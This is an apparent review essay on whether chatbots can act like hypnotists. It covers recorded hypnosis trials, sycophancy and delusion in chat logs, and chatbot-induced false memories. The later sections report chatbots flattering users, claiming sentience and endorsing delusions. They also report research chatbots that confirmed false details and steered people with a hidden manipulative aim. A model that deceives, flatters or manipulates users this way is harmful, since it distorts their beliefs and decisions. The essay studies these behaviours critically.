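Computers were giving hypnosis tests long before ChatGPT. Grant and Nash (1995), in *The Computer-Assisted Hypnosis Scale*, gave 130 people both a computer-administered test and the in-person Stanford Form C. They measured how people behaved, how deeply hypnotised they felt, and how involved they became in the relationship with the hypnotist. The computer-administered test compared favourably with the in-person one on all three measures. The result for involvement is the most surprising, since a program from the early 1990s could offer very little companionship.

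*Can I be hypnotised online?* (Arbige, 2026) also reports little difference in performance between online and in-person sessions. The article summarises doctoral research at Macquarie University in Sydney for the general public and gives no scores, so it is weaker evidence than Palfi and colleagues' figures. Arbige says that to be hypnotised online, people need to have the aptitude for it and to want it.

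These results make sense if, as Palfi and colleagues put it, all hypnosis is self-hypnosis. On that view, the hypnotist supplies instructions that listeners use to hypnotise themselves, so it shouldn't matter much whether the instructions come from a person or a loudspeaker.

### Treatment by recording and app

A suggestibility test lasts less than an hour, and nobody's health depends on it. Treatment trials test whether recorded suggestions have useful effects over weeks. They are harder to interpret because patients often improve for reasons unrelated to suggestion, so the choice of control group matters a great deal.

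*Self-Administered Hypnosis vs Sham Hypnosis for Hot Flashes* (Elkins, Arring and colleagues, 2025) compared hypnosis with an unusually good control. The researchers asked 250 postmenopausal women to listen to recordings every day. Half heard 20-minute sessions with a relaxing induction and imagery of coolness. The others heard white noise, which the researchers also labelled "hypnosis".

After six weeks, hot flash scores, which combine frequency and severity, had fallen by 53.4 per cent in the hypnosis group and 40.9 per cent in the white-noise group. At week 12, the reductions were 60.9 and 44.2 per cent. The women who heard no suggestions therefore got about three-quarters of the reduction. Elkins and colleagues credit the placebo effect, and the word "hypnosis" may well have helped, since it affects how people respond in the laboratory. But the trial had no untreated group, and some of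 the improvement might have happened anyway. Women needed at least 28 hot flashes a week to join, and people who enter a trial when their symptoms are bad tend to get somewhat better without treatment.

The extra benefit of real hypnosis is less certain than the trial's summary suggests. The summary reports a significant difference at week six, but the main analysis, which compared the two groups over the whole trial, fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). Other results were more favourable. For example, scores fell by at least half for 60.4 per cent of the hypnosis group, compared with 42.2 per cent of the white-noise group. These percentages leave out women without complete data, who made up about a third of the white-noise group but only a sixth of the hypnosis group.

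The missing women may be a sign that white noise wasn't a very convincing treatment. By week six, the hypnosis group was practising about 11 times a week and the white-noise group about seven. If the white-noise group had started to doubt the treatment, the two groups no longer had the same expectations, and that, rather than the imagery, could explain some of the difference between them.

Most of the other trials concern irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), which causes abdominal pain and changes in bowel habits. Anderson, Peters and colleagues (2024) tested an app called Nerva in *Comparison of Digitally Delivered Gut-Directed Hypnotherapy Program With an Active Control*. According to the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR), the control group got the same educational readings through an app but no hypnotherapy, for about ten minutes a day over six weeks. Monash University, the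 researchers' own institution, reports in *Hypnotherapy reduces Irritable Bowel Syndrome symptoms* that symptoms improved in 81 per cent of the hypnotherapy group and 63 per cent of the control group.

Readings about the bowel are a weaker control than fake hypnosis, because they give people less reason to expect relief and don't involve lying down and listening to a soothing voice. The 18-point gap could come from the suggestions, from daily relaxation or from hope. Simone Peters, one of the researchers, also provided the app's clinical content, so an independent trial would be valuable.

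The American College of Gastroenterology tells patients that they are likely to respond to app-delivered hypnotherapy regardless of their hypnotic susceptibility. If unsuggestible people improve just as much, the app may work mainly by getting people to relax every day, which would make its success weaker evidence that machines can hypnotise people. The meta-analysis of hypnotic treatments described earlier did find a link between suggestibility and outcome, though a weak one.

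Trials that compare a recording with a therapist have had mixed results. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Smartphone hypnotherapy misses noninferiority threshold in IBS trial* describes a study of 230 patients who received 12 weeks of online education, smartphone hypnotherapy or hypnotherapy with a therapist. The therapist saw patients in person for six 45-minute sessions and gave them exercises to do at home. The smartphone version failed a test of non-inferiority, which means the researchers couldn't rule out that it was less effective than the therapist by more than they had decided to tolerate. This result doesn't prove that the smartphone version was less effective.

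Children have done better with recordings, at least by that standard. *Home-based hypnotherapy self-exercises vs individual hypnotherapy with a therapist* (Rutten, Vlieger and colleagues, 2017) studied children with IBS or similar abdominal pain. After a year, treatment had succeeded in 62.1 per cent of those who used a hypnosis CD at home and 71.0 per cent of those who saw a therapist. The researchers judged the CD non-inferior, but their 90 per cent confidence interval included a success rate up to 18.9 percentage points lower for the CD. A therapist may well add something, even if a recording provides most of the benefit.

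Whatever therapists add, they can probably add remotely. In the pilot study *Online Group Hypnotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, therapists treated groups of patients by live video, and the results were comparable to those of hospital treatment. Most of the online patients preferred being treated online, and many of their positive comments were about how much easier it was to relax at home.

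### Words and voices made by AI

In the studies so far, people wrote the suggestions in advance. Language models can now write them on request, and some clinicians are learning to use these models. The American Society of Clinical Hypnosis' *Practical Masterclass on Using AI in Hypnotherapy* (2026) includes a fill-in-the-blank prompt for producing metaphors and suggestions, and covers voice cloning and material for patients to use at home. Some people have used a model without a clinician. Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, described hypnotising himself with ChatGPT, but one person's account of his own experience is not evidence that it works.

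The evidence is better on whether people will accept an AI's words and voice. In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025) studied mindfulness exercises. Like hypnosis, these exercises give calm instructions about attention and the body, but they don't normally suggest that anything will happen by itself. In one experiment, 93 people in Germany each rated 18 clips. Some of the texts were written by psychotherapists and others by ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an old model at the time. The voices were a professional actress, modern AI voices chosen for their calmness, and an older, more mechanical speech program.

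People were as willing to use the exercises in the modern AI voices as those in the actress's voice, and they were slightly more likely to think some of the AI clips were human. The mechanical voices did far worse. It made little difference who had written the text or whether ChatGPT had been given more specific instructions. In a second experiment, 50 people much preferred calm AI voices to excited ones and found the excited ones eerie. Diel and colleagues think the excited voices didn't fit the setting, but they didn't test the same voices in a setting where excitement would be appropriate, so people may just have disliked the voices.

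An AI voice can therefore sound suitable for this kind of work. The ratings don't show whether it has any effect, because participants heard only 30-second clips and did not do the exercises.

A study in Hong Kong gave people full hypnosis sessions. The evidence for it so far is a press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *No Judgement, No Awkwardness* (2026), issued by the Hypnosis Institute, which trains hypnotherapists. The researchers recruited people with family-related stress through Facebook and picked 48 of more than 400 applicants at random. Each participant heard two recordings of about an hour, one by a human hypnotherapist and one with an AI-generated script and voice.

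The AI session scored about 2.92 for stress relief and the human one 2.58. The release doesn't explain the scale or show how much individual ratings varied, so these averages are hard to interpret. It also reports that 41.7 per cent of participants rated the two sessions as equally effective, and that 62.5 per cent enjoyed the AI session more.

That preference is less decisive than it sounds, because 62.5 per cent of 48 is only 30 people. If the other 18 all preferred the human recording, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. There was apparently only one recording of each kind, so participants may have been choosing between two particular scripts and voices rather than between AI and hypnotherapists in general. The order of the recordings could also have affected their ratings, and the release doesn't mention whether half the participants heard the AI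 session first.

More importantly, the study measured relaxation and enjoyment, which people can also get from music or a warm bath. It included no control recording and apparently no test suggestions, such as telling listeners that an arm feels heavy, so it can't show that the AI hypnotised anyone. At most, it suggests that people who sign up for a hypnosis session find an AI-made one about as pleasant as a human one.

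A more careful trial of AI-written material is planned in a related field, imagery rescripting, in which people return to a painful memory in their imagination and change what happens. *Optimization of Imagery Rescripting Research Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a pilot registered in 2025, will use Google's Gemini model to write scenarios based on 80 participants' own memories of being criticised as children. The experimenters will check each scenario before anybody hears it. Although this isn't hypnosis, it would test imagery built around one listener's life, which a recording for the general public can't provide.

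No published trial appears to have tested how people respond to standard hypnotic suggestions that a language model wrote or spoke. Such suggestions would probably have some effect, because a synthetic voice reading the SWASH script is close to the recording that Palfi and colleagues used, and hypnotic scripts are formulaic enough for a model to imitate. It is much less clear whether a chatbot could do better than a recording by asking people what they feel and adjusting its suggestions. Comparisons of live and recorded suggestibility tests can't show this, because an experimenter who gives a standard test also follows a script.

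### Without an agreement

The evidence from recordings and computers is good enough to conclude that a machine can hypnotise someone who expects it and consents. A person who asks a chatbot for an induction and listens in voice mode with their eyes closed is in nearly the same position as the students who listened at home on headphones, and would probably respond about as much.

Unlike the participants in these studies, someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday and is still there at midnight, discussing hidden patterns in the universe, hasn't agreed to hypnosis and has no particular reason to expect an automatic response. They are also probably reading and typing, whereas most of the participants were listening to a voice and had set aside time to do nothing else. The success of recorded hypnosis removes the objection that a chatbot can't affect such a person because it isn't human, but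 it provides no evidence that an ordinary conversation can take the place of expectation and consent.

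## Which chatbot habits resemble a hypnotic induction, and how common are they?

A chatbot can talk somewhat like a hypnotist even when nobody has agreed to hypnosis. The table compares some common chatbot habits with the parts of a hypnosis session they most resemble, including the induction and the suggestions. A "close" match means a hypnotist could use the habit with little change, but the habit may not have the same effect in a chat.

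| Chatbot habit | Nearest part of hypnosis | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating and summarising the user's words | Describing what the person feels, such as tired eyes | Loose |
| Praise and validation | Rapport | Close |
| Imagery addressed to "you" | Suggested imagery, such as floating on a cloud | Close |
| Vague statements that the user completes | Permissive, indirect suggestions | Close |
| Presuppositions, which take a claim for granted | "As your arm gets heavier..." | Close |
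| Short parallel sentences and repeated phrases | Slow repetition of one suggestion | Loose |
| Memory of earlier chats | Fitting suggestions to the client | Loose |
| Spoken replies | The hypnotist's voice | Close in voice mode, absent in text |
| Hours of conversation | An induction of a few minutes | Loose |
| None | Announcing that this is hypnosis | Absent |
| Rare | Inviting a response that happens by itself | Mostly absent |
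| None | Formally ending the session | Absent |

Mirroring resembles a hypnotic induction less closely than it may seem. A hypnotist who mentions tired eyes describes a sensation the listener can check at that moment. A chatbot usually can't observe the user, so it works from what the user has typed. The user may still think, "Yes, that's right," but about what they wrote rather than what they feel in their body.

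Chatbots occasionally describe bodily sensations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, quote one that claimed to feel the user's feet on the earth, with "the minerals pulling the ache down and out". A hypnotist treating pain could say almost the same thing, because the sentence describes relief without effort. The researchers use it as an example of a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities and don't report whether the user's pain changed.

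Vague statements and presuppositions are easier for a chatbot to produce. "You may notice a change" leaves the listener to supply the change, and "when your hand starts to feel lighter" presupposes that it will. A chatbot that writes "you already sense where this is leading" does both. A chatbot with memory can also refer to a user's childhood or last week's argument, just as a hypnotist can draw on a client's life. But laboratory inductions work with the same script for everyone, so personal detail can't be essential.

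Chatbots most resemble a hypnotic induction in their wording and rapport, but these aren't the parts of an induction with the strongest evidence. Indirect wording has shown no advantage over direct wording. There is much better evidence for telling people that the procedure is hypnosis, which ordinary chats don't do.

### Mirroring in ordinary chats

People in conversation pick up each other's words, mostly without noticing. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, all between two and ten exchanges long. For any word or type of word, the score is:

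convergence = P(reply contains it, if the previous message did) − P(reply contains it)

Suppose ChatGPT uses the word "family" in 5 per cent of all its replies, but in 45 per cent of its replies to messages that contain the word. Its score for "family" is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

In English, the average mirroring score across 100 common nouns was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since an answer to a question about lentils has to mention lentils. Function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, depend less on the topic. ChatGPT scored 0.068 on these and users scored 0.035, so the chatbot still mirrored about twice as much. It mirrored more than users did in all eight languages.

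So chatbots normally mirror their users, even in conversations that nobody would compare to hypnosis. The mirroring didn't grow consistently from one exchange to the next, as it might if the chatbot were gradually drawing the user in. But the conversations were short, so the study can't rule out a slow build-up over hundreds of messages. The models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are also old now.

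Users mirrored ChatGPT about as much as people mirror each other in everyday dialogues, with function-word scores of 0.035 and 0.036 respectively. *Mind the Style* (2026) likewise found little sign that people adopted a chatbot's style during a short navigation task. Blevins cites one partial exception, a study by Chen and others of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, in which users' pronouns, but not their other words, gradually became more like the chatbot's.

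### Chat logs from people who came to harm

The most detailed figures come from a much less typical group. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by chatbot use, according to the users or their families. Some answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists had already written about some of the cases. The researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions, so we can't infer anything about chatbot users in general from the presence of delusional talk in the rest.

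The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067. The longest may have spanned many sessions, because people can return to a conversation for weeks. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81 per cent of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read logs and drew up 53 codes for user or chatbot behaviour, then reduced these to 28. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A code usually counted as present if it scored at least seven, but some codes, including those on self-harm and violence, needed a nine. To check the results, three people judged each of 560 code-and-message pairs. Gemini's results matched the majority judgment 78 per cent of the time.

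Gemini's accuracy varied greatly between codes. The last column below shows how many of its flags in this check were correct, according to most of the human judges.

| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Confirmed in check |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Grand significance for the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
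| Summaries of what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claims or hints of sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| A unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The figures for sentience and metaphysical themes seem fairly accurate, but those for grand significance and summaries are probably much too high. Adjusting those two figures to match the check would lower each to about 12 per cent, though the check covered too few messages for a reliable correction. The percentages are averages across participants, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415.

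Moore and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages showed sycophancy, although a chart in the same paper gives more than 70 per cent. Either figure is high, but they define sycophancy broadly, using six codes that include summaries of what the user said and ordinary encouragement such as "You're on the right track". The study also has no comparison group. A student getting help with an essay might receive just as much praise, so the logs can't show that praise set these conversations apart.

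After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or gave the user's ideas grand significance. These messages may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved are also more likely to talk about love and consciousness, and the longer conversations don't show that anyone entered a trance.

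Figures from ordinary use are much lower, though they measure something different. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Harmful potential in general was more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of the worst examples, the chatbot answered stories of persecution or claims of a grand spiritual identity with "CONFIRMED". OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania (cited in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, 2026). Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

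Among conversations that Claude users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This apparent preference gives companies a commercial reason to be careless about such habits, and may help explain why training on users' approval encourages them.

Neither study counted imagery, presuppositions, vague statements or rhythm, which are the chatbot habits closest to a hypnotist's language. So nobody has measured how common these habits are, in either troubled or ordinary conversations.

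### Who leads the conversation?

A hypnotist normally decides what to suggest, but in the logs the user often introduced the idea. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. One participant began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing.

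Some users developed rituals to control the chatbot. One asked it for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations. This looks more like a user hypnotising a chatbot than the reverse, and Riva and colleagues similarly liken role-playing prompts to hypnotic suggestions.

But users didn't lead all the time. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to model how each delusional message affected the ones that followed. In simplified form:

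log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + fading influence of the user's earlier delusional messages + fading influence of the chatbot's

The researchers estimated how strong each influence was at first and how quickly it faded. The half-life below is the number of further turns the influenced party takes before the influence falls by half. The last column converts the average influence over the whole dataset into a change in the odds.

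| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Delusional messages from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on its later ones, so once it had endorsed a false idea, it tended to keep doing so. A larger share of the chatbot's messages were delusional, 28.6 per cent compared with 15.3 per cent of the user's.

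A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse. This is evidence against the chatbot merely echoing people who would have written the same things anyway. It isn't proof, because the analysis infers influence from the order of the messages. A user who was becoming manic for other reasons might escalate while the chatbot did too, and that could show up in the model as influence. Human raters also rejected about a third of the user messages that the software had labelled delusional.

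Taken at face value, the results show that the user starts a theme and the chatbot keeps it going. In a hypnosis session, by contrast, the hypnotist usually knows from the start what response they want from the subject.

### The amplification spiral

*Characterising the spiral*, a 2026 review by researchers at King's College London and the Protestant University of Applied Sciences in Germany, proposes that AI psychosis develops through an "amplification spiral", an explanation that doesn't involve hypnosis. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the review attributes the spiral to three features of chatbots: linguistic alignment, sycophancy and "hyperpersonalised" replies, which fit the user's identity and interests unusually closely.

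Suppose a user writes that the numbers on passing cars seem meaningful. The chatbot answers in the user's own terms (linguistic alignment), which builds trust, as mirroring does between people. Personalisation lets it connect the numbers to the user's late father or unfinished novel. Because it is sycophantic, it avoids saying the numbers are a coincidence. The user returns with a more elaborate theory, and the process repeats.

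All three features have counterparts in hypnosis, some closer than others, mainly in rapport and in suggestions fitted to the client. But the proposal explains how a false belief grows through agreement, which doesn't require the user to feel that anything is happening by itself. Evidence for an amplification spiral therefore wouldn't be evidence for hypnotic suggestion.

The proposal fits the chat logs reasonably well, since mirroring and praise are both common there. But the chatbot's influence on itself is also prominent, which complicates the proposal because a chatbot that keeps repeating its earlier claims is being consistent as well as agreeable. Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’* reports that those who proposed the spiral caution that it is a hypothesis and that no published case has established that a chatbot caused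 a delusion.

### The "You're Not Crazy" case

Much besides language can be involved, as in the case of the young woman whose chatbot told her she was at the edge of something. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe her as a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took 40 mg a day of methylphenidate, a stimulant, and 150 mg a day of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. She had never had psychosis or mania, but described a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking".

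Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After what the report calls a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night pressing it for information. The chatbot warned that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and she could build an AI that sounded like him.

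Its best-known reply begins with reassurance: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck." A hypnotist might calm a nervous client similarly, but here the reassurance endorsed a false belief. The next sentence, "You're at the edge of something," doesn't specify what the "something" is, and she had an obvious way to fill it in. "The door didn't lock" presupposes that there is a door.

In the last sentence, the door is waiting for her "to knock again in the right rhythm". This is the least hypnotic part, because knocking is a deliberate act. A hypnotic suggestion would more likely describe the door opening by itself. The mention of a right rhythm also gives her a reason to persist, since any failure could mean she had used the wrong one.

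Several hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, spoke rapidly and believed she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotic medication. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. The doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. Three months later, after she had lost sleep while travelling, the delusions returned. She was again having long conversations with ChatGPT, but the newer model, GPT-5, seemed to her "much harder to manipulate". Her relapse with a less compliant chatbot is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o's particular phrases were the main cause the first time. The chatbot may have shaped and strengthened the delusion, but stimulants,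 sleep loss and grief are also plausible contributors. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes insomnia and stimulant use in other reported cases.

### Spiral personas

The chatbot language that looks most hypnotic appears in the "spiral personas" that spread on Reddit in spring 2025. Users, many of them talking to GPT-4o, reported that a character with its own name had "awakened" during their chats. These characters wrote at length about spirals, recursion, consciousness and a hidden flame, often in short, chant-like lines decorated with alchemical symbols. Some users came to see themselves and the character as a partnership. They posted its manifestos, campaigned for its rights and shared texts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots.

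Repetition and symbolic imagery make this writing sound like an induction. Its recurring terms are also vague enough for readers to supply their own meaning. "Recursion" has a precise meaning in programming, but in these texts it can mean self-awareness, spiritual growth or almost anything that repeats.

Metaphysical themes appeared in 41.7 per cent of chatbot messages and 19.3 per cent of users' messages in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Their code for these themes covers words like "spiral", "resonance" and "awakening". No comparable figure exists for ordinary users. It can't be estimated from Reddit posts, because people who publish their chatbot's manifestos are unusual, and one enthusiast can post hundreds of times.

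Some observers call these personas parasites because they seem to recruit people to spread them. Others think the users are role-playing, or sincerely trying to help what they take to be a conscious being. One user who spent months in such an exchange later reported increased suggestibility, dissociation and reduced pain, which resemble effects of hypnosis, along with unusual energy, talkativeness and grandiose delusions. The user had also been short of sleep. Mania would explain most of these effects at least as well as hypnosis, and feeling more suggestible doesn't show that the user would respond more to test suggestions.

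### What the conversations lack

Ordinary chats don't announce hypnosis, and they contain few clear suggestions that a response will happen by itself. The message about minerals drawing out an ache is the best example in the published logs. More often, chatbots offer interpretations ("this is emergence") or encourage projects. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, an interview study of affected users, some people publicised work they had done with a chatbot, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. These acts take deliberate planning, and a person can do them because of a false belief without feeling that they happened by themselves.

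Sharma and colleagues describe users who called the chatbot "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "I submit". Such extreme deference resembles the popular image of hypnosis, but asking for orders and following them is obedience rather than a response to suggestion. Some of these users may also have been enjoying a game of dominance.

Finally, Riva and colleagues point out that ethical hypnosis ends by explicitly restoring the person's sense of being in control. Chatbots have no equivalent routine. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, they tend to extend conversations and defer to the user, and they lack a way to slow down a conversation that is spiralling. This could make a harmful exchange last longer, whether or not suggestion is involved.

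### Sermons, therapy and fiction

Many other kinds of speech and writing have the features in the table. A preacher may address the congregation as "you", repeat a phrase in a steady rhythm and speak of doors, light and awakening. Therapists summarise what clients say, validate their feelings and remember what they heard last time, usually over many sessions. Horoscopes rely on vague statements that readers complete for themselves, and a novel can hold someone's attention for hours.

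Sermons and novels share these features, but few people would call them all hypnosis. If the features were enough, the term would cover so much ordinary communication that calling a chatbot hypnotic would mean very little. Sermons and novels can change people without hypnosis, by giving reasons, arousing emotion or offering company, and so can chatbots.

Chatbots are unusual in combining personal attention with constant availability. A preacher can't adapt each sentence to one listener, and a therapist isn't available at all hours. This combination is a good reason to study long chatbot conversations closely, but it could strengthen ordinary persuasion or emotional attachment just as easily as suggestion.

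## Do chatbots change memories and beliefs by suggestion or by argument?

Four signs would point to suggestion rather than ordinary persuasion when a chatbot changes someone's beliefs or memories. First, the change would feel involuntary, so the person might say that a belief just came to them instead of giving arguments for it. Second, the change would not depend on the quality of the reasons, since a suggestion need not contain any. Third, the change would be larger in people who expected it to happen without effort. Fourth, it would be larger in people with high hypnotic suggestibility.

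None of these marks is conclusive alone. Ordinary ideas also often seem to come to mind by themselves, people can comply without good reasons, and people are easier to persuade when they expect a source to be right. A link with hypnotic suggestibility would be the strongest evidence of suggestion, because there is little reason why people who respond to a hypnotist's suggestions about their arms should also be easier to convince with facts.

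### False memories of a robbery

The experiments that sound most like suggestion are about false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, three of the four groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained something false. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot.

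One group answered the questions on an online form, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted "police chatbot" that moved on to the next question without commenting. The third group's police chatbot ran on GPT-4 and commented on each answer, and the researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. When someone agreed there had been a camera near the car, it praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. The control group skipped the questions.

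Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly everyone took it again a week later. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details counted as a false memory.

| Group | False memories straight afterwards (out of 5) | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
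| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The generative chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as asking no questions, and about 1.7 times as many as the form. The scripted chatbot and the form didn't differ significantly, so the comments on people's answers made a clear difference and the chat format alone did not.

A week later, the generative chatbot group's false memories had not faded, but the control group's had nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups had shrunk from 1.28 to 0.82. The control group may have picked up false details from the first memory test, which asked, for example, whether one of the robbers had a tattoo.

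Chan and colleagues also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after using the generative chatbot as in the control group, with averages of 1.02 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3. But any answer that counts as a false memory scores at least 1, so the 0.48 average must include many zeros for false details that people did not accept. A group with more false memories would therefore have a higher average even if both groups were equally confident in theirs.

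### Why a misleading question isn't a hypnotic suggestion

Psychologists call questions like these suggestive in the interrogative sense. The question about the camera presupposes the car, and a person thinking about the camera may not stop to check whether there was one. According to The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Elizabeth Loftus, who pioneered this method and worked on the study, described slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question as one of the most powerful ways to alter memory. The misleading question works best if people notice nothing, whereas a hypnotist tells them openly what they are about to experience, and they notice it happening.

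The generative chatbot also applied pressure, the other element of interrogative suggestion. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have". The participant later reported having seen a tattoo. Gudjonsson's test uses the same kind of pressure, and scores on it are almost unrelated to hypnotic suggestibility.

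The experiment doesn't clearly show any of the four marks. Nobody asked participants whether the memories felt involuntary, and the answer would have revealed little, because true memories also come to mind by themselves. The chatbot gave people a reason of sorts for their answers. Someone who thinks the police have records of a tattoo can sensibly answer "yes" without remembering one, and on the memory test that answer looks the same as a "yes" from someone who pictures the tattoo. As for expectancy, people who found the AI more trustworthy were not significantly more likely to form false memories.

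Chan and colleagues tested 16 possible predictors of false memories, but not hypnotic suggestibility, absorption or dissociation. People formed more false memories if they were more interested in crime investigations, had less experience with chatbots or had more experience with AI in general. The last two findings are hard to interpret together, since people who have used a lot of AI have usually used chatbots.

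A second experiment used false statements instead of misleading questions. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to read an article. They then assigned each person to read an honest or a misleading summary of it, discuss it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or do neither. The articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and the chatbot, GPT-4o, mixed false points with true ones (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Participants then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

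People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. They were also less confident about the true ones than people in the honest conditions, whereas in the robbery study confidence in true memories stayed the same. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. According to the study's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance.

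A discussion may repeat a false point several times or hold people's attention for longer, which could explain this result without anything like hypnosis. Each condition also had only 36 people, and they took the test soon after reading about topics that had no personal importance to them.

False memories can form without a conversation, so a false memory alone doesn't show that a chatbot's conversational style influenced someone. In a related experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same images or versions altered by AI. Videos that AI generated from edited images produced about twice as many false memories as the unedited images did.

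Some older research on false memories is closer to hypnosis because researchers asked participants to imagine things. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to implant memories of entire events. About 30 per cent of the 423 participants formed a false memory. This rose to 46 per cent when researchers used details from the person's own life, asked them to imagine the event and did not show them a photograph of it. A chatbot with a long memory could also use personal details and ask people to imagine events, but neither of these chatbot experiments tested that.

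### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either three shopping decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, a harmful product might have a low price but require an expensive subscription. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

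The neutral version of the chatbot was meant to help people. One manipulative version had a hidden aim of steering them towards one of the harmful options, and was given their scores on a short personality test. A second also had a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and making the person feel good.

| Change in preferred option | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
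|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful shopping choices, 35.8 per cent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent with the manipulative one, but the effect is large with both sets of figures.

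Giving the manipulative chatbot a list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices. This is some evidence against a style-based explanation, because charm and flattery should have helped if style were the main cause. But the manipulative chatbot without the list was free to use the same tactics and was also told to consider each person's emotions and vulnerabilities, so the comparison doesn't clearly isolate the effect of style.

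A chatbot with a hidden aim also describes the options differently. If it plays down the cost of a subscription, it gives the customer a misleading reason to buy, but the customer can still choose the product deliberately. In the shopping scenarios, 13 per cent of people with the plain manipulative chatbot and 29 per cent of those with the tactical one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The others may not have noticed one, but that is different from feeling that their choice was involuntary.

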